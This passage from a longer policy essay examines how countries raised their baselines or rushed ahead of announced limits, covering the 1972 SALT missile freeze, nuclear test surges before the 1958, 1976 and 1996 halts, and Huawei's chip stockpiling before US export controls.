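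Cooper calls his historical evidence "circumstantial", and his selection of cases makes it look stronger than it is. The negotiations he chose, ABM, INF and START, all ended in treaties. Including the attempts to use MIRVs and cruise missiles as bargaining chips in SALT II would have lowered the success rate. He treats American MIRVs as part of the pressure that produced the ABM Treaty, which may be true, but they also led the Soviet Union to build its own MIRVs, which American negotiators spent years trying to limit.

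The sea-launched cruise missile already seems to be following the second step in Hayes's argument. The first Trump administration began the programme in 2018, the Biden administration cut its funding in 2023, and Congress restored the money in 2024. A future president who wanted to trade the missile away would have to overcome its supporters in Congress.

The plan may suit Russia better than China. Russia has an advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons that it might trade for limits on American ones, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-20. China's government has said that its arsenal is too far below those of the United States and Russia for it to join their negotiations. Cooper hopes that a modest American buildup would convince Beijing that it can't gain an advantage by racing. But if Beijing means what it says about parity, it will want to build another warhead for each one the United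 States adds before it negotiates.

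## How the 1972 missile freeze was counted

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers (silos, launch pads and submarine tubes) for five years at the level each country had reached. The negotiators had to decide what those levels were, and they were still arguing about submarines late on the night before the signing.

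### What the agreement froze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but each could finish those under active construction on the day they signed. Each could also keep the submarine launchers it had in service or under construction that day, and could add more by giving up older launchers. Neither could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles such as the Soviet SS-9.

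| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, in service or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without giving up older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after full replacement | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The land-based figures come from a letter that the State Department (1972) sent to Nixon in June. The agreement gives no number for land-based launchers, and the figure of 1,618 is an American estimate.

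The July cut-off, read literally, allowed either country to start new silos for five weeks after the signing. The delegations dealt with this in a side understanding. On 6 May the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, offered to observe both SALT agreements from the day of signature. The Americans accepted on 20 May, adding that neither side would do anything the agreements prohibited while waiting for them to take effect. The understanding therefore applied beyond the July cut-off, until the Interim Agreement formally entered into force on 3 October.

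Both countries still had at least a year to try to raise their baselines before the freeze. The talks had begun in November 1969, and on 20 May 1971 Nixon announced that the two countries would negotiate limits on some offensive weapons.

### Why counting construction rewards an early start

Suppose a silo takes eighteen months to build, a country can start ten extra silos a month, and it learns a year ahead that a freeze is likely.

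1. If only finished silos count, a silo started on hearing the news will be incomplete on the counting day. It adds nothing to the baseline, so there is little point in hurrying.
2. If silos under construction count too, everything started during the year is included. The country adds 120 launchers to its baseline without finishing one.
3. Starting a silo costs much less than finishing it. The country can spend a little before the count and pay the rest only if the freeze arrives.

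The third step greatly lowers how likely a freeze must be to justify starting early. In the earlier example, buying early had an extra cost of 10 and a gain of 50 if the freeze came, so it was worthwhile at any probability above 20%. If the builder commits only 1 of the 10 before the count and spends the other 9 only if the freeze comes, starting early is worthwhile at any probability above about 2.4%.

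The negotiators had a practical reason to count construction anyway. Without such a clause, the Soviet Union would have had to abandon half-built silos, while the United States, which had no land-based launchers under construction, would have lost nothing. The clause probably allowed Moscow a little over 100 more launchers. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) cites Soviet archival records that show 1,293 of the newer land-based missiles in 1972. Adding the 209 older ones that American intelligence counted gives 1,502, 116 short of the 1,618 in the State Department's letter. The comparison is rough because it mixes Soviet and American figures.

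The word "active" made it somewhat harder to pad the count. The State Department told Nixon that neither country could resume construction it had suspended before the freeze. A government that dug a hundred holes to claim as launchers would have had to keep working on them until the signing, in view of the other side's satellites.

### Exchanging old launchers for new ones

The replacement rule let each country swap obsolete launchers for modern ones. It covered land-based launchers of types first deployed before 1964 and launchers on older submarines. Once the Soviet Union had 740 submarine launchers, it had to retire an old launcher for each one it added, and it had to start dismantling the old launcher by the time the new submarine began sea trials.

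The total stayed constant on paper. But of the Soviet Union's 209 old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles, 134 stood on open pads, where an attacker could easily destroy them, and each of these entitled the country to a new missile tube on a submarine. The United States could likewise trade its old Titan missiles for 54 extra tubes, enough for about three submarines. A rule like this rewards keeping old equipment in service until the count, even if it has almost no other use.

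### How many submarines the Soviet Union had

The agreement needed a Soviet baseline for submarines, but American intelligence agencies had confused the matter. They had reported that the Soviet Union was speeding up construction of its modern Y-class submarines, most of which carried 16 missiles, and had started the 42nd. In early 1972, Odeen and Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff sent Henry Kissinger a memorandum, *SALT and New SLBM Intelligence*, calling these estimates "significantly inflated". Analysts had noticed submarines leaving the yards in an odd order and mistaken this for faster construction. The yards had actually slowed down while they modified the design, lengthening the hull by 25 feet.

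Moscow had already learned the inflated figures from press leaks and from remarks that Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, made to Semenov. Washington had expected its proposed freeze to allow 43 to 45 Y-class submarines with 690 to 720 launchers. The corrected figures were 41 submarines and about 604 launchers, so the offer was less attractive to Moscow than Washington had thought.

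On 17 May, nine days before the signing, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave Kissinger Moscow's new instructions to its delegation. As Kissinger (1972) relayed them to Smith, the instructions put the Soviet force at 48 modern submarines, operational and under construction. The National Security Council staff suspected that Moscow was adding nine British and French submarines to its own 37, although that makes 46, not 48. Four days later Kissinger (1972), in *Backchannel Message*, told Smith that the baseline should be 41 to 43, which "corresponds to real situation".

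The figure of 48 submarines may have originated with Kissinger. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* from Moscow on 25 May, he explained how he had calculated the Soviet ceiling. He started with the 41 to 43 submarines that American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had, then added enough boats to replace the launchers on two older types, the diesel-powered G class and the nuclear-powered H class. That gave 48. Replacing the old land-based missiles as well gave 62. Kissinger's 48 was the number the Soviet Union could have after scrapping its old submarines, but Moscow now presented it as the number it already had. Leonid Smirnov, the Soviet deputy premier, replied that Nixon had agreed in March to 48 without counting the diesel boats. Dobrynin also disputed Kissinger's account.

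Both governments had by then accepted final limits of 62 submarines and 950 launchers for the Soviet Union. The baseline determined how many old launchers the Soviet Union would have to scrap to reach them. Smirnov proposed a baseline of 768, counting 16 launchers on each of 48 submarines, which would have required 182 replacements. The American figure of 740 required 210. Kissinger objected that the Senate would reject an agreement that let the Soviet Union go on building for years without retiring anything.

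Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message*, explained that the delegation reached the baseline of 740 by working backwards from the ceiling of 950. Subtracting the 209 old land-based missiles left 741. The delegation then checked that 740 fell within the intelligence estimate. The CIA's estimate implied 608 to 652 launchers on Y-class submarines, and the G and H classes had another 100, for a total of 708 to 752. Smith called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure".

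The delegation had also proposed defining "under construction" to cover submarines on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. The Soviets had not accepted this definition, and the agreed statements published with the treaty do not contain one. Silos are dug in the open, but submarines are built inside construction halls, so it was harder for outsiders to see when work on a submarine began. With a fixed number, the two sides did not have to agree on that starting point.

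When Kissinger and the Soviet negotiators resumed talks at 11:30 p.m. on 25 May, the Soviets accepted the figure of 740 and agreed that it included the H class, but they would not include the diesel-powered G class. Kissinger proposed leaving the G-class boats out of the count unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on them, and the final protocol has a rule to this effect.

This compromise kept the figure of 740 but changed what it covered. Smith's calculation had included the diesel boats, which by Kissinger's figures carried 60 or 70 of the 100 older launchers. Without those boats, the American estimate of the Soviet force was roughly 640 to 690, so Moscow could add about 50 to 100 launchers, or three to six submarines, before it had to scrap anything. Kissinger asked Smith, in a cable the State Department later published, how 60 short-range missiles on submarines that had to surface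 to fire could amount to a "free ride". The old missiles had little military value, but excluding them from the count allowed the Soviets to deploy more new ones.

Parts of the rule were still unclear after the signing. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, American officials planned to tell Moscow that it couldn't trade in G-class submarines for modern ones, and they were still drafting their interpretation of when dismantling had to begin.

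### Whether the talks changed the pace of Soviet building

The Soviet missile force was growing quickly when the talks began. An undated count in the CIA's *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment*, apparently from the late 1960s, lists 168 SS-9s and 570 to 590 of the smaller SS-11s. The archival table lists 982 SS-11s by 1970. In a memorandum, the CIA (1970) credited satellites with finding 215 new silos at intercontinental missile bases between March 1969 and March 1970, and another 65 at bases for shorter-range missiles. Those 280 silos equalled more than a quarter of the American land-based force, although work on some may have begun before the satellites detected them.

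Growth then slowed sharply. The archival totals, which leave out the oldest missiles, are 1,254 for 1970, 1,308 for 1971 and 1,293 for 1972. Work on new SS-9 silos had stopped before the talks opened. The CIA's *Status of SS-9 ICBM Deployment* (1970) reported that no new groups had been started after August 1969.

Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, later claimed that the SS-9 slowdown had been a signal, and that Washington missed the chance to respond by going ahead with its Safeguard missile defence. An American analysis published by the State Department was sceptical. Satellites found three new SS-9 groups after the talks resumed in Vienna in April 1970, but some of this work had stopped by September or October. Allowing for site preparation time, the analysis placed the decision to start around January or February, during a recess in the talks, and the decision to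 stop in August or September. This timing doesn't fit a steady signal of restraint or a sustained effort to get silos counted.

In 1971, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird raised another alarm. He said that Soviet deployment had seemed to slow in December and January, but that a new type of silo had appeared in February and March. The newspaper report *Missile parity fears* quotes him calling it part of an apparently extensive construction programme, "clearly planned months ago". The CIA's intelligence estimate *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* was less alarming. It judged that the large deployment programmes of the 1960s had "run their course" and that the new silos were part of a phase of improving quality, in which the Soviet Union would probably convert existing silos to the new designs.

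Soviet submarine construction continued at a higher rate. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes on the agreement, put the rate at eight or nine submarines a year and warned that without a freeze the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years. At that rate, each year without an agreement added roughly 130 to 140 launchers to the baseline the two sides would eventually adopt. Although the notes were written to show what the freeze had prevented, they also say that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway.

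Moscow was plausibly building up its forces so that a freeze would start from a higher baseline. It had refused to discuss a freeze in 1967, when it was behind, and by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, told senators in July 1972 that the Soviet Union treated the talks as a contest for advantage. He argued that American eagerness for an agreement had encouraged Moscow to wait for further concessions (U.S. Senate, *International Negotiation*, 1973). If he was right, delay gave the Soviet Union better terms as well as a larger force to count under the freeze.

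The timing of silo construction suggests that the Soviet Union was not padding its baseline. A government that was padding should start as many silos as it can shortly before the count and keep work on them active. The Soviet Union stopped beginning new SS-9 silos before the talks opened, let some of the silos it began in 1970 go dormant, and had almost no net growth in its newer land-based missiles during the last two years. The submarine slowdown is weaker evidence against padding, because Moscow still hoped to leave submarines out of the agreement. Dobrynin said as late as April 1972 that including them would be very difficult, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

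Podvig's documents also suggest that the Soviet build-up followed an internal schedule. They are official documents and notes made at the time, from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's senior defence-industry official from 1974 to 1990. Podvig concludes that the inertia of the military industry and the lack of any mechanism to restrain it drove the build-up. Moscow approved three new missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos. In his view, internal factors, and not necessarily arms control agreements, also limited the size of the programme.

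His evidence is much stronger for the 1970s than for the late 1960s, the years that matter most here. The published table begins in 1970, and his account of the earlier planning debate relies on later histories and interviews. He reports no evidence that Soviet planners ordered silos to raise the count, but he was investigating whether they wanted the ability to strike first, not how they prepared for a freeze. On present evidence, the Soviet Union would probably have built most of the silos without the talks. The clearest attempt to raise the baseline was the claim of 48 submarines, which required no construction.

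### What the freeze left out

The agreement limited launchers but not warheads per missile. The State Department stated in its letter that the United States could go on converting its silos for Minuteman III and its submarines for Poseidon, which both carried multiple warheads. A newspaper article from the period, *Soviet Satellite Believed Able to Intercept Others*, reported that Poseidon was going onto 31 of the 41 American missile submarines, with 10 to 14 warheads on each missile. Those submarines had 496 launch tubes, so at ten warheads per missile they could carry nearly 5,000 warheads without adding a launcher.

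The Soviet force followed a few years later, and by 1978–79 almost 500 of its land-based missiles carried multiple warheads, more than 3,000 in all. Upgraded SS-11s of the early 1970s typically missed by about a kilometre, while the best missiles of 1979 missed by about 400 metres. By 1979 the Soviet Union had also rebuilt more than 800 silos, many of them to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion.

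Bombers were also outside the freeze. The Soviet Union had wanted any limit on offensive weapons to include American aircraft based abroad and on carriers, and the talks nearly deadlocked over this in late 1970. The compromise of May 1971 set the issue aside. Mobile land-based missiles were exempt too, although the United States declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet Union planned to deploy about 260 missiles of one mobile type by 1985, but gave up that type in the SALT II negotiations and continued with other mobile types.

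Much of this effort was already under way before the freeze, rather than displaced by it. Soviet engineers began developing the SS-18 in 1969 and its two smaller companions in 1970, before the two governments had agreed what to count. The freeze did not restrict these programmes and may have made them more important. In 1985 Thomas Schelling complained that negotiators had argued about numbers while neglecting accuracy and warheads per target (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

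The United States gave up few launchers by agreeing to the freeze, because the agreement was due to expire in 1977 and the next American missile submarine could not enter service before 1978 or 1979, even if the navy hurried. A temporary limit has little effect on a country that would have spent those years on design work. According to another State Department *Editorial Note*, Dobrynin complained to Kissinger that the American programme seemed timed to begin just after any freeze ended.

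### The reversal on a freeze

Washington proposed a freeze in 1967, when it was ahead in missiles, but Cooper notes that Reagan opposed one in the early 1980s because he thought the United States had fallen behind. He was partly mistaken, since the United States still had more strategic warheads in total. But its intelligence agencies thought its land-based missiles were becoming almost defenceless. A 1978 estimate predicted that within ten years only about 17 of the 1,000 American missiles in silos would survive a Soviet attack, while about 670 Soviet silos would survive an American one. American analysts had estimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet flight tests showed 350 to 400. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy American silos in 1991 barely matched the level Washington believed it had reached a decade earlier.

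## Nuclear tests hurried before announced halts

Nuclear tests are easier to count than unfinished missile silos because each test has a date, usually down to the minute, and both Washington and Moscow eventually published official lists. Governments knew in advance roughly when at least three limits on testing would begin: the 1958 moratorium, the 150-kiloton limit of 1976 and the comprehensive ban of 1996.

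### The 1958 moratorium

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing from 31 October if the Soviet Union stopped too, which left American weapons designers ten weeks to test. The U.S. counts below come from the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), and the Soviet counts come from *Испытания ядерного оружия и ядерные взрывы в мирных целях СССР* (Андрюшин, Богдан and colleagues, 1996), an official Russian list.

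| 1958 | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 2 |
| February | 1 | 3 |
| March | 1 | 8 |
| April | 1 | 0 |
| May | 11 | 0 |
| June | 10 | 0 |
| July | 9 | 0 |
| August | 6 | 0 |
| September | 9 | 2 |
| October | 29 | 17 |
| November | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **77** | **34** |

The United States carried out more nuclear tests in 1958 than in the previous three years combined, but many of them came before Eisenhower's announcement on 22 August. Hardtack I, a series of 35 tests in the Pacific, ran from 28 April to 18 August and included two explosions of about 9 megatons each. The three Argus tests, which sent small warheads about 300 miles above the South Atlantic, began on 27 August, five days after the announcement, which was too soon for them to have been organised in response.

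The other tests after the announcement were the 37 of Hardtack II, held in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II*, the series began as Millrace, a proposal from the University of California's weapons laboratory for underground and safety tests. Eisenhower withheld approval for months because he didn't want to jeopardise the disarmament talks or the moratorium itself. He approved the series on 28 August, six days after announcing the halt, and it then grew to 37 tests. The laboratories would probably have carried out many of these in 1959 anyway, so they brought tests forward more than they added them.

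The expected halt may also partly explain Hardtack I. Los Alamos says that the Atomic Energy Commission and its two laboratories asked for an unprecedented number of tests for 1958 because a moratorium looked more likely by late 1957. If so, the rush began well before the notice period. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the burst of testing partly to the coming moratorium and partly to an arms race that was speeding up regardless. The test lists can't separate these two causes for the summer tests, but the October dates point strongly to the moratorium. The Americans fired four devices on 22 October and seven more on 29 and 30 October. Another device, Adams, hung armed under a balloon throughout 31 October until the crew lowered it and disarmed it shortly after midnight.

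Most of these last tests were tiny. The 37 tests released about 46 kilotons in total, roughly three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and one test produced nearly half of that. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation HARDTACK II* classifies 19 as weapons tests and 18 as safety experiments, which check whether a warhead would produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off by accident. Three of the safety experiments gave no measurable yield, as intended. Another, Neptune, released the energy of 115 tons of TNT.

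### The Soviet tests of 1958

Soviet testing had two peaks. One came in March, when Soviet scientists set off eight devices in ten days. On 31 March the Soviet government announced a unilateral halt and called on the other nuclear powers to follow. Because it chose its own stopping date, it could finish the tests it wanted first, and it seems to have done so.

The United States kept testing through the summer. The Soviet Union resumed on 30 September and exploded 19 devices over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 26 days. Six had yields of a megaton or more, and the whole autumn series totalled almost 13 megatons, about 280 times the yield of Hardtack II, the American series of the same weeks. The United States had already done its large tests in the Pacific, while the Soviet Union had not tested over the summer. The Soviet tests in October may therefore have been as much an attempt to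 catch up as a rush to beat a deadline.

The Soviet Union had not accepted the American date for the halt. It tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, after talks on a permanent ban had opened in Geneva. The United States kept to its halt anyway, and no Soviet test followed.

### How long the halt lasted

The moratorium, which Los Alamos describes as "primarily a gentlemen's agreement", lasted almost 34 months. The Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961 and carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest in history, at more than 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing two weeks later and held 96 tests in 1962, when a ban on atmospheric testing was in prospect. That ban, signed in August 1963, still allowed underground tests.

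The rush to test in 1958 did not prevent the halt, and there is no evidence in the record that it caused the halt's collapse three years later. It probably made the halt easier for American designers to accept, because it had answered some of their most urgent questions. It also gave them practice in testing underground. Seven of the Hardtack II tests took place in tunnels, some of which leaked radioactivity. The laboratories never fully solved the problem of leaks, but they had started working on it before the 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests.

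In the preface to the Russian list, the atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov complains that moratoria usually damaged Soviet testing capacity seriously and that rebuilding it took extraordinary efforts. A halt can therefore weaken the ability to test even while the old results stay useful. The 59 tests of 1961 suggest that the preceding halt did no lasting damage, or that Moscow had spent part of it preparing to resume testing.

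### The delayed start of the 150-kiloton limit

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing.

The limit itself was fairly easy to accept. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, writes that missiles with multiple warheads had greatly reduced the need for extremely large tests. Both governments also wanted an agreement to strengthen a still-fragile détente. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), a fact sheet issued on the day the limit began, adds that each country could use its own equipment to distinguish explosions of this size from earthquakes.

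The treaty gives no reason for the delay, and two explanations are plausible. One is that the negotiators needed time for a companion agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used to stimulate gas wells. Without it, a government could have called a large weapons test peaceful. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American government document, says that Washington put off ratification because the treaty would have been incomplete without the companion agreement. But that explains the late ratification better than the late start, because the limit took effect eight weeks before the two countries signed the companion agreement.

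The other explanation is that one or both governments wanted to finish a programme of large tests. The American list is at least consistent with this. It records 42 tests in the 20 months before July 1974, only one of them at 200 kilotons or above, and 44 tests in the 21 months of the notice period, twelve of them that large. The laboratories tested at about the same rate but did more of the large tests that were about to become illegal.

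Between 12 and 24 American tests in the notice period exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Twelve were above it, and the Department of Energy gives the yields of another twelve only as a range of 20 to 200 kilotons.

None of the twelve largest tests took place in the first ten months. Preparation probably explains some of the delay, because a large underground test needs a deep hole, and the one for the Muenster test was 4,765 feet deep. Seven of the twelve took place in the last three months, including two within half an hour of each other on 17 March 1976. The United States then held no tests for eight weeks, and none above 20 kilotons until late July. This timing fits the pattern of stockpiling, but it doesn't show why the negotiators chose the date, because the laboratories would have used the time whatever the reason.

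Soviet annual totals show no surge. The Soviet Union carried out 24 tests in 1972, 17 in 1973, 21 in 1974, 19 in 1975 and 21 in 1976, counting peaceful explosions. These totals don't show how many tests exceeded 150 kilotons, so they would not reveal a shift towards larger tests like the American one.

The rush did not visibly weaken the limit. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, but FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records that both countries announced in 1976 that they would observe the threshold until then. The American list gives no yield range above 150 kilotons for any test after the 1976 announcements. But designers who needed data from a 500-kiloton explosion had been able to get it before the limit applied, so the treaty constrained new large warheads much more than ones already tested.

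### France before the comprehensive ban

By 1995, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a treaty that would ban all nuclear tests. France had not tested for three years. In June, its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight underground tests in French Polynesia, to run from September until the following May. He said that France would then support the ban.

France's stated purpose was to make further testing unnecessary. Chirac said that France needed the data to maintain its weapons by computer simulation, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits*. The defence minister, Charles Millon, called the tests "particularly successful scientifically" and said that laboratory simulation could begin within months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban* (1996). Millon was not a neutral judge, but the purpose makes sense, because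 a simulation has to match real explosions before anyone can trust it to replace them.

France also needed new data more than the superpowers did, because another test is usually worth less to a laboratory that has already done many. The CTBTO, the organisation set up to monitor the ban, counts 210 French tests in total, compared with more than 1,000 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union.

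The political damage was far greater than Chirac's advisers had expected. Protests and boycotts of French goods spread across several countries. Polls showed French opinion turning against the tests, and The Independent reported that the plans had fuelled demands for independence in France's overseas territories. Chirac stopped after six tests, the first on 5 September 1995 and the last on 27 January 1996, according to Paradowski (2021). The CTBTO puts the last test at 120 kilotons, but *France's Nuclear Tests* lists none in the series above 97. Strategic analysts told The Moscow Times that the political damage almost certainly outweighed the military gain.

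The effect on the treaty is harder to judge but may have been positive. Nuclear powers had been arguing over whether the ban should exempt very small explosions. In August 1995, before the first test, France accepted an Australian formula that prohibited any nuclear explosion. The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last* noted that this would rule out the small tests that the American, British and Russian militaries wanted to keep. *France's Nuclear Dilemmas* (2020) says that the protests were apparently part of why France accepted the formula, and that France's military establishment had reportedly argued for allowing explosions of 100 to 300 tons.

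If that account is right, the rush helped produce a stricter ban in two ways. The outcry over the tests gave Chirac a reason to offer a concession, and the data expected from them made a total ban easier for France to accept. The second effect resembles Nixon's reported Trident promise to the Joint Chiefs, except that the French tests had a fixed end. Critics feared instead that the tests would encourage India, Pakistan and China to take a harder line.

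### China's last tests

China had never joined the moratorium. It tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996. Its total of 45 tests was by far the smallest of the three countries that tested most in the 1990s. After its test of 8 June 1996, the government said it would hold one more before September, to ensure the safety of its weapons, and then stop. China held that final test on 29 July and began its halt the next day.

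China seems to have been finishing its test programme rather than rushing to test before the treaty. It had also tested twice in 1992 and twice in 1994, so its pace did not increase as the treaty approached. The deadline seems to have determined when the programme stopped, and perhaps which experiments came last. Until June 1996, China insisted in the negotiations on a right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions. It gave way at about the time it announced its last test.

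The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and France and China signed it. It has never entered into force, but neither country has announced a nuclear test since. France has closed its Pacific test site, which would make a return to testing slower and more expensive.

### What a later limit cannot take back

A treaty can eliminate any weapon that inspectors can find and count, as the INF Treaty did with missiles that both sides had already deployed, but it cannot eliminate the results of a nuclear test. Those results survive in archives, computer codes and the memories of the people who designed the device, and a government that handed over one copy could not prove that it had no other. In 1996, six years after the last Soviet test, Mikhailov wrote that the results would matter for Russia's defence for many years.

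A believable backdated cut-off can remove the advantage of building missiles before a freeze, because negotiators can deny credit for any built after a past date. This remedy does not work for nuclear tests, because a laboratory keeps what it learned from them, so hurrying still gives an advantage however strict the authorities are. Developers would likewise keep what they learn by training AI models before a cap.

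A treaty can still reduce the value of knowledge gained from tests by banning a whole class of weapon, because a proven design for that weapon has little use while the ban holds. The design remains valuable in case the ban collapses, since a country that has tested it can return to production faster. A shorter notice period also helps by leaving less time to learn from tests before the halt.

A hundred missiles can threaten more targets than ten, but one successful test of a warhead design serves for every copy, and a second test of the same design adds much less. A laboratory can therefore gain only so much by hurrying, because it has a limited number of designs and questions ready to test. This may be why the American rush of 1974–76 changed the size of tests but not their frequency, and why Chirac could stop at six tests, apparently without giving up on simulation.

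Test results are also useless as bargaining chips, because a state can't give them up. They still make a limit easier for that state to accept, as they probably did in France, but they can make it less attractive to other states, as the early American MIRV tests did for Moscow. India had tested only once, in 1974, when it refused to sign the comprehensive test ban in 1996. One of its objections was that states with long test records could go on improving their weapons without explosions. India tested again in 1998.

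## Chinese stockpiling before chip controls, 2019 to 2025

American export controls do not stop chips that reach Chinese companies before the controls take effect. The United States has tightened these controls repeatedly since 2019, often after months of rumours, so Chinese companies have had several chances to buy early.

Some of the rules restrict sales to particular companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, a phone and telecoms equipment maker, on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to send it American goods. Other rules cover particular products, and since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. Nvidia has designed weaker chips for the Chinese market to stay within the limits. Many of the rules also apply to foreign factories that use American equipment or software, as nearly all makers of advanced chips do.

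### Huawei's inventories in 2019

Huawei had reason to expect trouble well before May 2019. Washington had cut off ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, for several months in 2018, and that December Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request. According to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020), Huawei began stockpiling chips soon after the arrest. It probably started earlier, since Caixin Global (2019) noted that its raw materials rose by 86.5% in 2018, which would be hard to achieve in December alone. The Council on Foreign Relations also mentioned reports of unusually heavy buying in the second half of that year.

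Stockpiling then sped up. A memory supplier told Caixin Global that Huawei was ordering millions of units while the rest of the market was slowing. An assembler said Huawei asked it in February 2019 to stock more American parts and double its phone production. Huawei told suppliers it wanted a year's worth of inventory, according to Notebookcheck's *Huawei has stockpiled up to a 12-month supply of parts*.

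Huawei's *2019 Annual Report* shows how much it had in stock by the end of that year.

| Billion yuan | 2018 | 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 35.4 | 58.5 | 65% |
| Work in progress in factories | 17.1 | 27.1 | 59% |
| Finished goods | 26.3 | 52.2 | 99% |
| All inventories and contract costs | 96.5 | 167.4 | 73% |
| Revenue for the year | 721.2 | 858.8 | 19% |

The 167.4 billion yuan is the value of Huawei's inventories on 31 December, although CnTechPost reported it as money Huawei had spent. If inventories had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have reached about 115 billion yuan, so the excess is about 52 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion.

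Raw materials make up less than a third of that excess. Finished goods make up about 40%, and the reason for that buildup is less clear. Huawei may have built phones and base stations early, as the assembler's account suggests. It may also have had trouble selling phones abroad after May 2019, when Google withdrew its apps from Huawei's handsets.

Suppliers helped to pay for the buildup. Huawei took 14 days longer on average to settle its bills in 2019, and the amount it owed suppliers rose by 41 billion yuan, equal to more than half of the 71 billion yuan increase in its inventories. Huawei also wrote down 3.8 billion yuan of inventory, compared with 5 million yuan the year before. This included parts and half-finished goods that it might not be able to use because of the blacklisting, since a stock of one component is worth little if another is missing.

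Some outside estimates of the buying were probably too high. PhoneArena's *Huawei built up a year's worth of chip inventory expecting a ban* cites the brokerage CLSA's calculation that Huawei's purchases added 8% to the chip industry's revenue growth in the first quarter of 2019. Worldwide chip sales were a little under $100 billion a quarter at the time, so 8% would be nearly $8 billion. Huawei's stock of raw materials grew by only about $5.7 billion over 2018 and 2019 combined. The estimate could still be right if Huawei quickly built most of the chips into other goods.

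### The 120 days of 2020

Huawei designed many of its own chips, and the blacklisting did not stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, from making them. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department announced that any foreign factory using American equipment would need a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. The rule took effect the same day.

The rule in the Federal Register (2020) exempted chips only if the factory had started producing them before 15 May and shipped them by 14 September, so an order that TSMC had accepted but not begun did not qualify. This was narrower than the 120-day grace period described in press reports. Fortune (2020), for example, wrote that TSMC would still complete orders placed before 15 May and due before September.

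The 1972 missile freeze also exempted work already under way, but builders had at least a year's warning. The Commerce Department set its cut-off on the day it announced the rule, so Huawei gained nothing from extra chips started during the 120 days.

It is doubtful that Huawei used the grace period to stockpile chips through a widely reported $700 million order with TSMC. Taiwanese media reported the order, which was for TSMC's most advanced chips, according to The Financial Express' *Huawei to stockpile more chips as US tightens technology restrictions*. Chinascope's *Huawei Placed Emergency Order with TSMC* dates the order to 18 May and adds that, according to sources in Japan, TSMC refused it. *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reports that TSMC confirmed in July that it had stopped processing new Huawei orders on 15 May. An order placed on 18 May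 would also have been too late for the exemption.

The larger rush had started months before, in late 2019, when TSMC began raising output of Huawei's Tiangang chip, the most important component of its 5G base stations. TSMC shipped more than two million of them before the cut-off, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. At one point the orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand.

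TSMC's accounts are consistent with stockpiling that started early. Chinese customers, including Huawei, provided 22% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2020, or about NT$78 billion. That was 34% more than a year earlier, while TSMC's total revenue grew by 22%. Compared with the previous quarter, revenue from Chinese customers grew by 20% and total revenue by 15%, but rounding in the published percentages could explain nearly all of that difference. Any surge during the grace period was too small to show up clearly in these figures.

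In August Washington also restricted Huawei's purchases of ready-made chips that other companies had designed. This time the exemption covered chips in production before 17 August, which again had to ship by 14 September, according to EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Imposes New Restrictions on Huawei*.

### The A800 and H800 in 2023

After the first US controls on AI chips in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, designed to stay just inside the limits. Buyers now knew that Washington was willing to restrict AI chips, and these versions were an obvious next target.

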